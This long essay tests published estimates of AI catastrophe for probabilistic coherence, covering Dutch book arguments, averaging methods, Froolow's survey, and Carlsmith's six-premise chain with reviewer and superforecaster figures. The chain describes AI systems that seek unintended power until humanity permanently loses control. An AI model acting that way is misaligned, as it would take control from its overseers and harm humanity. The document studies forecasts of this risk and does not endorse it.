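# Testing published estimates of AI catastrophe for probabilistic coherence

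## What coherence is, and what it can show when the true risk is unknown

An estimate of AI catastrophe is the probability someone assigns to AI causing civilisation-scale harm, usually human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People in the field often call it P(doom). The term apparently comes from a 2009 comment on the discussion site LessWrong. It spread in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, when Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other prominent researchers began to warn publicly of the risks.

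Published estimates of the risk span almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put it below 0.01% in 2024, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts it above 95%. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the 1,321 who answered a general question about extinction and disempowerment gave figures from 0% to 100%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of those answers run from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

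We usually judge forecasters by comparing their predictions with what happened. When a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 70% of them. No such record exists for AI catastrophe. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If humanity reaches 2100 unharmed, that outcome will count heavily against people who gave catastrophe a 95% chance, but it will barely separate someone who said 1% from someone who said 5%, since they gave survival a 99% and a 95% chance.

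However, we can already check whether a forecaster's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. Someone who puts 10% on a disaster caused by AI and 6% on a disaster from any cause, AI included, has made a mistake, and a reader can spot it without knowing anything about AI.

### Who publishes estimates

Many of the best-known figures come from individuals, often in interviews. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes two: Bengio's "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", and a 10–25% chance from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". A lone number gives a checker almost nothing to test unless its author has also published answers to related questions.

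Surveys of researchers reach many more people. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The figures above come from the 2023 round, in which Grace and colleagues asked how likely it is that further progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The answers depend a good deal on who is asked. An audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on an adapted version of the question before the event began. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap between this and the researchers' figures partly to self-selection. Kauk put the original question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of them gave answers in a narrow range, from 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk doubts that these are independent judgments, because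 the models' training data probably include the published polls.

Forecasting panels are the most useful source for checking coherence, because each member answers many linked questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 with 169 forecasters. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 89 of them as experts and 80 as superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions. The two groups argued for four months with incentives to persuade each other, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views. FRI now also surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in waves. In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, it asked for the probability of a global catastrophe caused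 by AI and of one from any cause, under different assumptions about the speed of AI progress. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert answers for the period to 2100, if progress is rapid, as 10% for a catastrophe caused by AI and 15% for one from any cause. A forecaster who gave the first a higher probability than the second would be incoherent, because every catastrophe caused by AI is also a catastrophe from any cause.

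### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

"Catastrophe" covers at least three events in this literature, and a comparison between numbers is worthless if they refer to different ones.

Extinction means the death of all or almost all humans. The XPT counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually, so the catastrophe must be dying out early. She adds that the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be a disaster if intelligent, sentient successors replace it.

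An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. It includes extinction, but also outcomes that leave people alive. Greaves's examples include a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, and an oppressive regime that uses technology to control the whole world permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes a version specific to AI, in which humans stay numerous and even prosperous but lose their influence over the direction of civilisation and any realistic way to regain it. Not all forecasters include this case. *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, a page of forum comments, describes a study that counted extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", and defined collapse partly as annual world output below $1 trillion. The study would therefore exclude a future in which humans are powerless but still produce more than that.

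In LEAP's questions, a global catastrophe means that over a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. Astral Codex Ten notes that perhaps nothing in recorded history would qualify, since the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's population, but over decades.

Extinction is by definition a kind of existential catastrophe. Extinction before 2100 must also involve a global catastrophe, because if no more than 10% of people died in any five-year period, a population of eight billion would still number well over a billion at the end of the century. But existential and global catastrophe don't imply each other. A tenth of humanity could die and the rest recover completely, or humanity could lose control of its future without mass death. A forecaster may therefore rate either one as more probable without being incoherent.

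### The rules

The standard axioms of probability, as Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states them, are that every probability lies between 0 and 1, that a statement true by logic alone has probability 1, and that the probability of one or the other of two incompatible events is the sum of their probabilities. Add the notion of a conditional probability, P(A|B), which is the probability of A on the assumption that B happens, and four working rules follow. (AGI below stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do what humans can do across most work.)

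- Complements sum to 1: P(A) + P(not A) = 1. A person who gives 5% to extinction by 2100 must give 95% to no extinction by 2100.
- A narrower event cannot be more probable than a broader one that contains it: if A cannot happen without B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). With 20% on global catastrophe by 2100, a forecaster may give extinction by 2100 6%, but not 25%.
- The product rule gives the probability that two things both happen: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). A 50% chance of AGI by 2050, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it arrives by then, make a 5% chance of both.
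- The law of total probability joins separate cases into one figure: P(A) = P(A|B) × P(B) + P(A|not B) × P(not B). If the risk is 10% with AGI by 2050 and 2% without it, and AGI by 2050 has a 50% chance, the overall risk is 6%.

The product rule works for any number of steps, as long as one judges each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened. Steps of 60%, 50% and 20% give 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 6%. Such a sequence is a chain, and its product is a decomposed estimate. One can compare it with the same person's direct estimate, which is a single answer for the whole event.

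The law of total probability makes the overall estimate a weighted average of the conditional ones, so it has to lie between them. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% with AGI and 2% without it cannot coherently say 15% overall. A checker can catch this conflict even if the forecaster never stated the probability of AGI.

### The Dutch book argument

The classic argument that opinions should obey these rules comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who treated a degree of belief as a price. Someone who gives an event a 10% probability should be willing to buy or sell, for $10, a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that guarantees one side a loss. De Finetti called degrees of belief coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

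A person might give a 10% probability to a global catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 and 6% to a global catastrophe from any cause in the same period. A bookmaker sells this person a ticket for $10 that pays $100 if the AI-caused catastrophe happens, and buys from them a ticket for $6 that pays $100 if a catastrophe from any cause happens. The person is now down $4, and there are three possible outcomes.

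| Outcome by 2100 | Ticket the person bought (AI-caused) | Ticket the person sold (any cause) | Total, with the $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No global catastrophe | 0 | 0 | −$4 |
| Global catastrophe, not caused by AI | 0 | −$100 | −$104 |
| Global catastrophe caused by AI | +$100 | −$100 | −$4 |

The person loses in every row. If a person's prices violate the axioms in any way, a bookmaker can choose bets that guarantee that person a loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955. Roughly, if a person's prices obey the axioms, no set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

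The person in this example may never lose any money. They may decline the bets, never meet such a bookmaker, or meet one who takes the opposite side of each bet and so hands them a sure gain. With extinction, nobody could collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that the trouble with incoherence cannot be that it will in fact lead to losses. But the prices are inconsistent even if nobody bets. The any-cause ticket pays out whenever the AI ticket does, and in some other cases too, yet this person prices it lower. The two numbers cannot both be right in any possible state of the world, which is enough for checking forecasts.

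Philosophers have objected that full coherence would require people to be certain of every logical truth, including ones too complicated for them to work out. The objection has some force here, because a forecaster who has not worked through the arithmetic of a shrinking population might reasonably fail to notice that extinction by 2100 implies a global catastrophe on the way. The oversight is excusable, but the forecaster's estimates still conflict.

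### What a violation proves, and what a pass does not

A violation proves that at least one number is wrong, but not which one. Our bettor could remove the conflict by raising the any-cause figure from 6% to 10%, lowering the AI figure from 10% to 6%, or moving both to a value in between, and the rules of probability give no reason to prefer any of these. With a chain of steps, more numbers could be wrong. If a person's steps multiply to 6% and their direct estimate is 20%, the error could be in any of the steps, in the direct estimate, or in several of these.

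The size of a conflict does at least set a minimum for the error. Let *n* be the correct percentage for the AI-caused event and *b* the correct percentage for the any-cause event, so that *n* cannot exceed *b*. The AI figure is then too high by 10 − *n*, and the any-cause figure is too low by *b* − 6. Together these come to 4 + (*b* − *n*), which is at least 4, so one of the two numbers must be off by two percentage points or more. (Two points matter far more near 1% than near 50%, which is a reason to measure such conflicts in log-odds, as the signed gap does.)

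Coherence tests apply to the estimates of a single forecaster. LeCun and Yudkowsky disagree enormously about the risk, but that isn't evidence that either of them is incoherent. Two group medians can also conflict even if every member of the group is coherent, because the medians may come from different people.

Passing the checks does not show that a forecaster's estimates are accurate. One forecaster could answer 0.001% to every question about AI catastrophe, whether it concerns extinction or global catastrophe, under rapid or slow progress, and another could answer 99% to all of them. Both would pass, though at most one could be close to the truth. Each gives the correct complement, 99.999% for the first and 1% for the second. Because each forecaster's answers are all equal, neither rates a narrow event above a broad one, and the weighted average of their answers for rapid and slow progress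 matches their overall answer. The second forecaster can even supply a chain of three steps at 99.7% each, which multiply to about 99%.

Coherence does help with accuracy in one sense, but the benefit is easy to overrate. Suppose the bettor moves both figures to 8%. One can score each pair of numbers by the sum of its squared errors, taking 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. The total falls from 0.0136 to 0.0128 if there is no global catastrophe, from 0.8936 to 0.8528 if there is one that AI did not cause, and from 1.6936 to 1.6928 if AI causes one. The revised pair is more accurate than the bettor's earlier numbers whatever happens, but the bettor has learned nothing about AI by revising them. If the real risk is 0.1%, or 60%, then 8% is still badly wrong.

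## Making two estimates comparable before testing them

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the path to an AI catastrophe into six steps and estimated the risk at about 5%. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, put the risk at 15%. As Froolow points out in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), these are estimates of different things. Carlsmith's figure covers the years to 2070 and allows for the possibility that nobody builds AGI in that time. The Fund's figure assumes that AGI arrives, and it has no deadline for the catastrophe.

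Both differences raise the Fund's number. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2070 and there is no risk without it, the Fund's 15% falls to 7.5% before any adjustment for the deadline. Froolow lists one more difference, which lowers the Fund's number. The Fund counted only catastrophes from AI that escapes control, while Carlsmith's figure, as Froolow reads it, includes deliberate misuse.

### What has to match

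Before calling two estimates contradictory, a checker should make sure that they refer to the same event, deadline and cause, come from the same person at the same time, and make the same assumption about future policy. A mismatch on any of these can make consistent estimates look contradictory.

The event is the easiest thing to get wrong, because people use "doom" to mean several different outcomes. A forecaster can coherently give extinction by 2100 a 3% chance and existential catastrophe by 2100 a 15% chance, since the second event includes the first. Even when people agree on the wording, they may interpret it differently. Froolow found that survey respondents asked about "Aligned" AI had different ideas of what the word meant.

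The risk of catastrophe by a later date can't be lower than the risk by an earlier one, so estimates of 2% by 2050 and 8% by 2100 are coherent, but 8% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 are not. Some authors convert their figures to annual rates, which look much smaller than a total for the century. For example, a constant annual risk of 0.013% comes to about 1% over 78 years.

Estimates can also differ in which causes they cover. Someone might put 4% on a catastrophe from AI that escapes control and 7% on a catastrophe from AI of any kind, with the other three points covering people who use obedient AI to do the damage. Excluding that misuse matters because Froolow's respondents gave an average probability of only 62.5% that AGI would not be deliberately set to a catastrophic task, which leaves 37.5% for the case the Future Fund wanted to exclude.

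Journalists often put numbers from different people side by side. One researcher gives AGI by 2050 an 80% chance, a colleague at the same company thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI would be catastrophic, and the head of the company puts the overall risk at 5%. Nobody at the company has to believe the 40% that comes from multiplying the first two numbers, because no single person gave both.

People also change their minds between estimates. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate from 5% to about 10% but, as far as Froolow could find, didn't publish new figures for the steps. The new estimate is about twice the product of the 2021 steps, but the difference reflects a change of opinion between the two dates.

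Assumptions about policy are harder to spot because forecasters often don't state them. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 20% if governments do nothing new and at 5% if they agree on strict controls, and gives strict controls a 60% chance. The overall risk is then 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%. The forecaster could say "20%" in a speech about the need for regulation and "11%" in a survey without contradiction. Froolow's survey had a similar problem, because some respondents assumed that no other disaster would destroy humanity first and others did not.

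### Why group medians mislead

Surveys and panels usually publish a median for each question. The product of the medians for the steps can differ from the median for the whole even when each forecaster's estimates are coherent, so comparing the two is not a reliable test. This can happen with three imaginary forecasters who each judge two steps, the second assuming the first has happened, and report the correct product as their overall estimate.

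| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Forecaster B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Forecaster C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

The median product is 0.09, but the product of the medians is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The group therefore looks incoherent by a factor of almost three, even though each person's estimates are coherent. This happens because A and B disagree about which step is the unlikely one, which leaves C's middling answer as the median for each step. The product of the medians is then C's estimate, although most of the group thinks the overall outcome is improbable.

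The arithmetic mean doesn't help much. The mean for each step is again 0.5, so the product of the means is again 0.25, while the mean of the three products is 0.14. Geometric means (the cube root of the product of the three probabilities) do agree, giving 0.127 whether one averages before or after multiplying the steps. But the geometric mean of the probabilities that step 1 happens is 0.36, and so is the geometric mean of the probabilities that it doesn't. These add up to about 0.7, although the probabilities that an event does and doesn't happen must add up to 1.

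If the same people answer both questions and each rates extinction no higher than global catastrophe, the group's median for extinction cannot exceed its median for global catastrophe. If it does, at least one person's answers are incoherent. Medians don't reliably preserve products or sums, so checking those requires each person's answers. To test a product, a checker multiplies each person's estimates for the steps, compares the result with that person's direct estimate, and then summarises the differences across the group.

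### How the choice of average changes a headline

Two people can also get very different headline figures from the same answers by averaging them differently. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who give an event probabilities of 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%. A popular alternative is the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), takes the *n*th root of the product of all *n* forecasters' odds, and converts the result back into a probability. Here it gives 3.2%.

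The difference grows when forecasters are further apart. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, took the 163 answers on extinction caused by AI from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and converted them to annual risks for 2023 to 2100. The geometric mean of odds was 0.0055% a year, the median 0.0129% and the arithmetic mean 0.12%. Over the whole period these rates come to roughly 0.4%, 1% and 9%. Grilo first had to drop seven answers of exactly zero, since a single zero makes a geometric mean zero whatever everyone else thinks. (The forecasters themselves differ far more than the averages do. The answer at the 95th percentile is 489,000 times the answer at the 5th.)

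The best-known case is Froolow's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Froolow adapted Carlsmith's six steps to the Future Fund's question and put them to 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Respondents judged how likely it was, once AGI existed, that people would have strong incentives to use it, that aligned systems would be harder to build than misaligned ones, and so on up to an existential catastrophe. They also estimated the overall risk directly. Froolow then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the question of why we see no aliens. For each question, a computer picks one respondent's answer at random. It then multiplies the six answers together and repeats the process 5,000 times. The headline result was a risk of 1.6%, and about half of these synthetic forecasts were below 3%.

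Froolow's explanation is that high and low answers don't cancel out when the probabilities in a chain are multiplied. Six steps at 60% multiply to about 5%. Replace one 60% with 10% and the product falls below 1%, and no high answer elsewhere can make up for this, because no step can exceed 100%. The arithmetic is right, but it explains the large number of low forecasts better than the headline figure. Froolow's essay and replies to readers contain enough figures to work out how the choice of average affected it.

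| Calculation from the same survey | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct estimates, geometric mean of odds | 23.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiplied | 18.7% |
| Arithmetic mean for each step, then multiplied | 9.74% |
| Synthetic forecasts, arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
| Each respondent's own product, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Synthetic forecasts, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

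Much of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%, which Froolow presents as the effect of taking uncertainty seriously, comes from averaging after multiplying the steps together instead of before. The geometric mean of odds gives great weight to answers near 0% and 100%. Most of the steps have answers near 100%, so it raises their averages, but most of the products are small, so it lowers the average of the products. With the arithmetic mean, the fall nearly disappears (9.74% against 9.65%), because the expected product of independent draws equals the product of their expected values. The small remaining difference comes from missing answers and chance.

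Several commenters objected that the Future Fund had asked for a probability one could bet on, and that this calls for the arithmetic mean. One of them tested the headline estimate of 1.6% against Froolow's results, in which 7.6% of the synthetic forecasts put the risk above 35%. If 7.6% is the chance of living in a world with that much risk, such worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall risk, so an estimate of 1.6% breaks the law of total probability.

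Another commenter imagined someone whose chance of winning a bet is either 1% or 49%, with equal probability. A win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. The overall chance of winning is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average and is worth taking. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 9%, and a person who trusted that figure would refuse the bet, expecting to lose $11 on average.

Froolow conceded that there was a case for the arithmetic mean and claimed only a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds. Froolow mainly wanted to show that any single average hides the spread and can therefore mislead people who act on it. This is fair, but the spread of answers in a survey is not necessarily a spread of possible worlds. Two respondents may both answer 50%, one because survival seems to depend on something like a coin toss in 2040, and the other because alignment is either easy,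 with a 99% chance of survival, or hard, with a 1% chance. The 1.6% figure is also sensitive to outliers. It rose to about 7% when Froolow left them out, including the lowest tenth of answers.

Commenters accepted that the geometric mean of odds can be sensible for pooling the forecasts of equally well-informed people. Finding the expected probability from a distribution of possible risks is a different task. If one accepts the synthetic forecasts, their expected probability is 9.65%, which is within the 7% to 35% range where the Future Fund did not expect to change course.

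Drawing each step from a different person breaks up everyone's chain of reasoning, so the resulting estimates may not be acceptable. One commenter gave the example of Aida, who gives all six steps 10%, and Bjorn, who gives them all 99%. Aida's product is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so the arithmetic mean is 47%. Mixing their answers at random gives an expected product of 0.545⁶, or 2.6%, because 62 of the 64 possible combinations are mixtures that neither of them believes. Froolow found some correlation between respondents' answers but judged it too weak to overturn the main conclusion.

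### The signed gap

Once two estimates from the same person refer to the same thing, one can measure how far apart they are. The signed gap is the log-odds of the direct estimate minus the log-odds of the estimate that the person's other answers imply:

signed gap = ln(*d*/(1 − *d*)) − ln(*m*/(1 − *m*)),

where *d* is the direct estimate, *m* the implied one, and ln the natural logarithm. Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe 1% directly, but their steps multiply to 0.2%. The log-odds are −4.60 and −6.21, so the signed gap is about +1.6. Raising *e* to the power 1.6 turns this back into a ratio: the direct estimate has odds five times as high as the implied one.

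This conflict is only 0.8 percentage points. Log-odds measure proportional differences for rare events and treat both ends of the scale alike. Moving from 95% to 99% also changes the log-odds by about 1.6, because it cuts the chance that the event doesn't happen by a factor of five. Log-odds fail only for answers of exactly 0% or 100%, where they are infinite. Froolow replaced those answers with 1% and 99%, so a respondent who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%.

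Small gaps often come from rounding. People tend to answer 1%, 5% or 10%, not 0.7% or 8%. A forecaster might think that each of three steps has a 43% chance, which makes 8% overall, but write 40% for each step and 10% for the whole. The written steps multiply to 6.4%, so the signed gap is +0.5 even though the forecaster's beliefs are coherent. To check for this, one can work out which values the rounded answers could stand for. Each 40% could mean anything from 35% to 45%, so the product could be anywhere from 4.3% to 9.1%. The 10% could mean anything from 7.5% to 12.5%. These ranges overlap, so the answers don't prove a conflict.

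Rounding can distort estimates more when they are near zero. A forecaster who believes 0.2% but treats 1% as the smallest answer worth writing down creates the whole gap of +1.6 by rounding alone. Questionnaires that invite decimals or odds avoid some of this distortion.

In Froolow's survey, the gap is much larger when computed from each person's answers than from the group averages for each step. Froolow compared the average direct estimate of 23.2% with the 18.7% from multiplying the averages for the steps, and judged the answers "quite internally valid". The signed gap between these two figures is only about +0.3. But the respondents' own products average 2.3%, which makes the gap about +2.6. Because the log of the geometric mean of odds is the average of the log-odds, +2.6 is also the average of the individual gaps, apart from the effect of missing answers. On average, people's direct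 estimates had odds about thirteen times as high as their own steps implied. A minority may account for much of this, since ten of the 42 respondents gave at least one step a probability below 10%.

The plus sign means only that the direct route gave the higher number. As with any incoherence, it doesn't show which route is wrong. With estimates of 1% and 0.2%, both may be wrong. If the right answer is 5%, for example, both are too low, although 1% is closer.

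## Multiplying the steps and comparing the result with the direct estimate

Calculating a signed gap requires two numbers from the same person: a direct estimate and the product of the step probabilities. Keeping these numbers independent is harder than multiplying the steps, because people who know one number tend to adjust the other towards it.

### How to run the test

If the chain ends with "all of these steps happen by 2070", the direct question must be about that same event, because a question about AI catastrophe in general also covers catastrophes that skip one of the steps.

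The direct question should normally come first, because someone who has just multiplied six numbers and got 5% is unlikely to then give a direct estimate of 20%. With enough respondents, it is better to randomize the order, so that about half start with the direct question and the rest with the steps. If the gap between the product and the direct estimate is much smaller among those who started with the steps, they were probably working out the product and copying it.

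The steps then follow in order, and each question repeats what the respondent should assume: "Suppose that such systems exist and that companies have strong reasons to build them. How likely is it that...?" Respondents shouldn't see the running product until they have finished.

Imagine a respondent who directly estimates a 15% chance of a catastrophe, then gives its four steps probabilities of 70%, 60%, 50% and 30%. The steps multiply to 6.3%, so the signed gap is about +1.0 in natural log-odds. Rounding doesn't explain the gap. Even if each step were five points higher, the product would be only 9.4%, while the direct estimate was probably at least 12.5% before rounding.

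The checker can usefully show respondents the conflict and ask which answer they would change, but should keep the original answers as well as the revised ones. Almost anyone can make their numbers agree once they see the conflict, so the revised answers are weak evidence of how coherent the person's original estimates were.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain comes from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand the world well enough to see how gaining power over people would affect those objectives. The worry is that they will seek power nobody meant them to have, because power is useful for almost any objective.

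In plain words, the six premises and their probabilities are these. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| By 2070: | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
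| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first number comes from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't argue for in the report. He doubts premise 2 mainly because collections of specialised tools might do most of the work without a system that plans. For premise 3, he expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any circumstances, but he is much less sure how difficult it is to build one that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually meet. He gives premise 4 a 35% chance of being false, largely because earlier, smaller failures would put people on their guard. The trillion dollars of damage in premise 4 is only about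 six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of what premise 5 describes.

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith would raise it "by a percentage point or two" for catastrophes from power-seeking AI that don't fit all six premises. For example, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. The resulting 6% or 7% is not a direct estimate, since he gets it by adjusting the product, and it covers more scenarios than the product does.

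Carlsmith doesn't publish a direct estimate separate from the chain. He says the whole picture feels like "a very specific way things could go", and such visions of the future are usually wrong. On the other side, most of the people he discusses the subject with are worried about it, which could push his numbers up. He tried to account for both in the probabilities for the premises, so his overall impressions may already be included in the steps. That is a sensible way to form an opinion, but it leaves no separate estimate to compare with the product of the steps.

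His central estimate also moved between about 1% and 10%, a difference of 2.4 in log-odds, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. If a forecaster this changeable gave the direct estimate on a gloomy day and estimated the steps on a cheerful one, the signed gap could be +2.4 even if the beliefs he held at any one time were consistent. Forecasters should therefore answer both sets of questions in one sitting.

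When Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, he gave no new probabilities for the premises, but we can calculate which changes would have been enough. Raising premise 1 or premise 4 to 100% would bring the product only to 7.9%. Raising premise 2 to 100% would give 6.4%, and raising premise 6 to 100% would give 5.4%. Only premise 3 or premise 5 could bring the product above 10% on its own, and either would have to rise from 40% to about 78%. Smaller changes to several premises would also be enough. For example, the product is 10.3% with premise 4 at 80% and premise 5 at 65%.

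### The same argument in fewer steps and in reverse

Carlsmith knew that multiplying many steps can bias the result, and he restates the argument in three other ways in an appendix to the report. The first has three premises: such systems become possible and affordable (65%), harmless ones are much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones (35%), and dangerous ones that people put to use disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is 4.55%, which he also rounds to 5%.

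The 35% is lower than the 40% in the longer chain because it no longer assumes strong incentives. If there is an 80% chance of strong incentives, and a 40% chance of premise 3 with them, then by the law of total probability, 35% overall implies a 15% chance of premise 3 without them. Carlsmith did expect a lower figure in that case, since people with little reason to build such systems would be less tempted by dangerous ones.

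However, the two versions are slightly incoherent with each other. Any future in which all six original premises are true is also one in which the shorter chain's three premises are true, so the shorter chain's product should be at least as high as the longer chain's 5.1%, but it is 4.55%. Changing the 20% to 23% would fix this. The signed gap is only about −0.1, well within what rounding can produce, but the comparison shows that one can test two chains against each other even without a direct estimate.

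The other two versions ask for the probability that things go well. With three steps, there is a 35% chance that such systems don't become possible in time. If they do, there is a 65% chance that harmless ones aren't much harder to build, and if they are, an 80% chance that the dangerous ones still don't cause a catastrophe. One can't multiply these three numbers, because any one of the lucky breaks is enough. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is instead

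0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80 = 95.45%.

This is exactly 100% minus 4.55%, because each positive answer is 100% minus its negative counterpart. The same is true of the six-step version. Carlsmith deliberately made the probabilities consistent across all the versions, and doubted that the exercise removed much bias, because he was so used to thinking in terms of the six premises. The agreement is therefore little evidence of whether he would have reached 95% if someone had asked him about survival first. To find out, one would have to give the positive version to people who had never seen the negative one.

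### What the reviewers found when they multiplied

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Carlsmith worked, asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists twelve who let him publish their comments, ten of them by name.

Their overall figures range from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares objected to the six-step structure and instead used three steps with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, kept all six steps and gave them probabilities of 55%, 80%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 80%. These multiply to 3.5%, the same as Tarsney's listed overall figure.

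If a person's overall estimate matches the product of their steps to one decimal place, they most likely got it by multiplying the steps, since people who judge the overall probability separately rarely match the product that closely. Such an estimate can't be used to test whether the person's direct judgment agrees with their steps.

Two reviewers compared the result of their steps with their direct estimate. Ben Garfinkel's steps implied 0.4%, which surprised him. He wrote in the discussion under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. If we take that as 2%, the signed gap is +1.6 percentage points. Garfinkel thought the number of steps might have biased the product downwards, even if the argument does depend on many things all being true. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, drew the probability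 distribution that his six answers implied and added that his real one was "somewhat more pessimistic".

Both gaps are positive, but they are weak evidence about reviewers in general. Garfinkel was recalling what he would have said before he did the multiplication, and knowing the answer makes that hard to recall. Reviewers whose product matched their direct judgment also had less reason to mention the comparison.

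The order of the task also made the comparison harder. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* instructed reviewers to read the report before answering, so they had seen Carlsmith's six probabilities, and the 5% they multiply to, before giving their own. Knowing that figure could have pulled both the product of a reviewer's probabilities and the reviewer's direct estimate towards 5%, making the gap between them smaller.

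### The Good Judgment study

Open Philanthropy later repeated the exercise with superforecasters. It recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have the superforecasters review the report and make their own predictions.

Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, first answered on their own in September 2022. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge each other's views and other superforecasters added their own judgments. The questions reopened in May 2023 for final changes. The headline figures are medians of everyone's final answers.

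| Premise | Median | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Harmless systems much harder to build | 58% | 42% |
| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. An existential catastrophe | 40% | 0.2% |

After three premises, the superforecasters' running product is 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. They ended up about 25 times lower than him because of the last three premises, mostly premise 5, where their median is an eighth of his. Premise 6 accounts for a factor of more than two, but it is partly a moral question about whether a future run by AI systems would be bad. It isn't obvious that skill at predicting elections or wars helps much with that question.

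The superforecasters' median for all six premises together was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the separate premises, for a signed gap of +1.6. This looks like the same pattern as Garfinkel's, but these are group medians, so we need the individual answers to confirm it.

Good Judgment's survey asked forecasters whether the product of their probabilities differed significantly from the probability they would have given if they had estimated it directly, and in which direction. The question came in the final section, after the premises, and the survey first told forecasters about the concern that a chain with many premises gives results that are too low, and listed two possible reasons. A forecaster who replied that the direct estimate would have been higher might have been reporting a real difference, or might have found the explanation convincing. Asking for a direct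 estimate on the first page would have avoided both problems.

### Running the test person by person

The individual answers from the first round, in September 2022, are public, so one can multiply each person's steps and compare the result with their overall figure. This is possible for seventeen of the twenty-one people. Of the other four, one left a premise blank, one gave an overall figure of only "less than 1%", and one gave two overall figures, 20% and around 0%. The fourth answered everything twice, for two definitions of strategic awareness, and only the averages are available.

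For twelve of the seventeen, the overall figure matches the product to within rounding. For a thirteenth, both are zero. The table shows four of the matches and all four mismatches.

| Forecaster | Product of the six steps | Stated overall figure | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert 3 | 7.8% | 7.7% | 0.0 |
| AI expert 6 | 0.041% | 0.04% | 0.0 |
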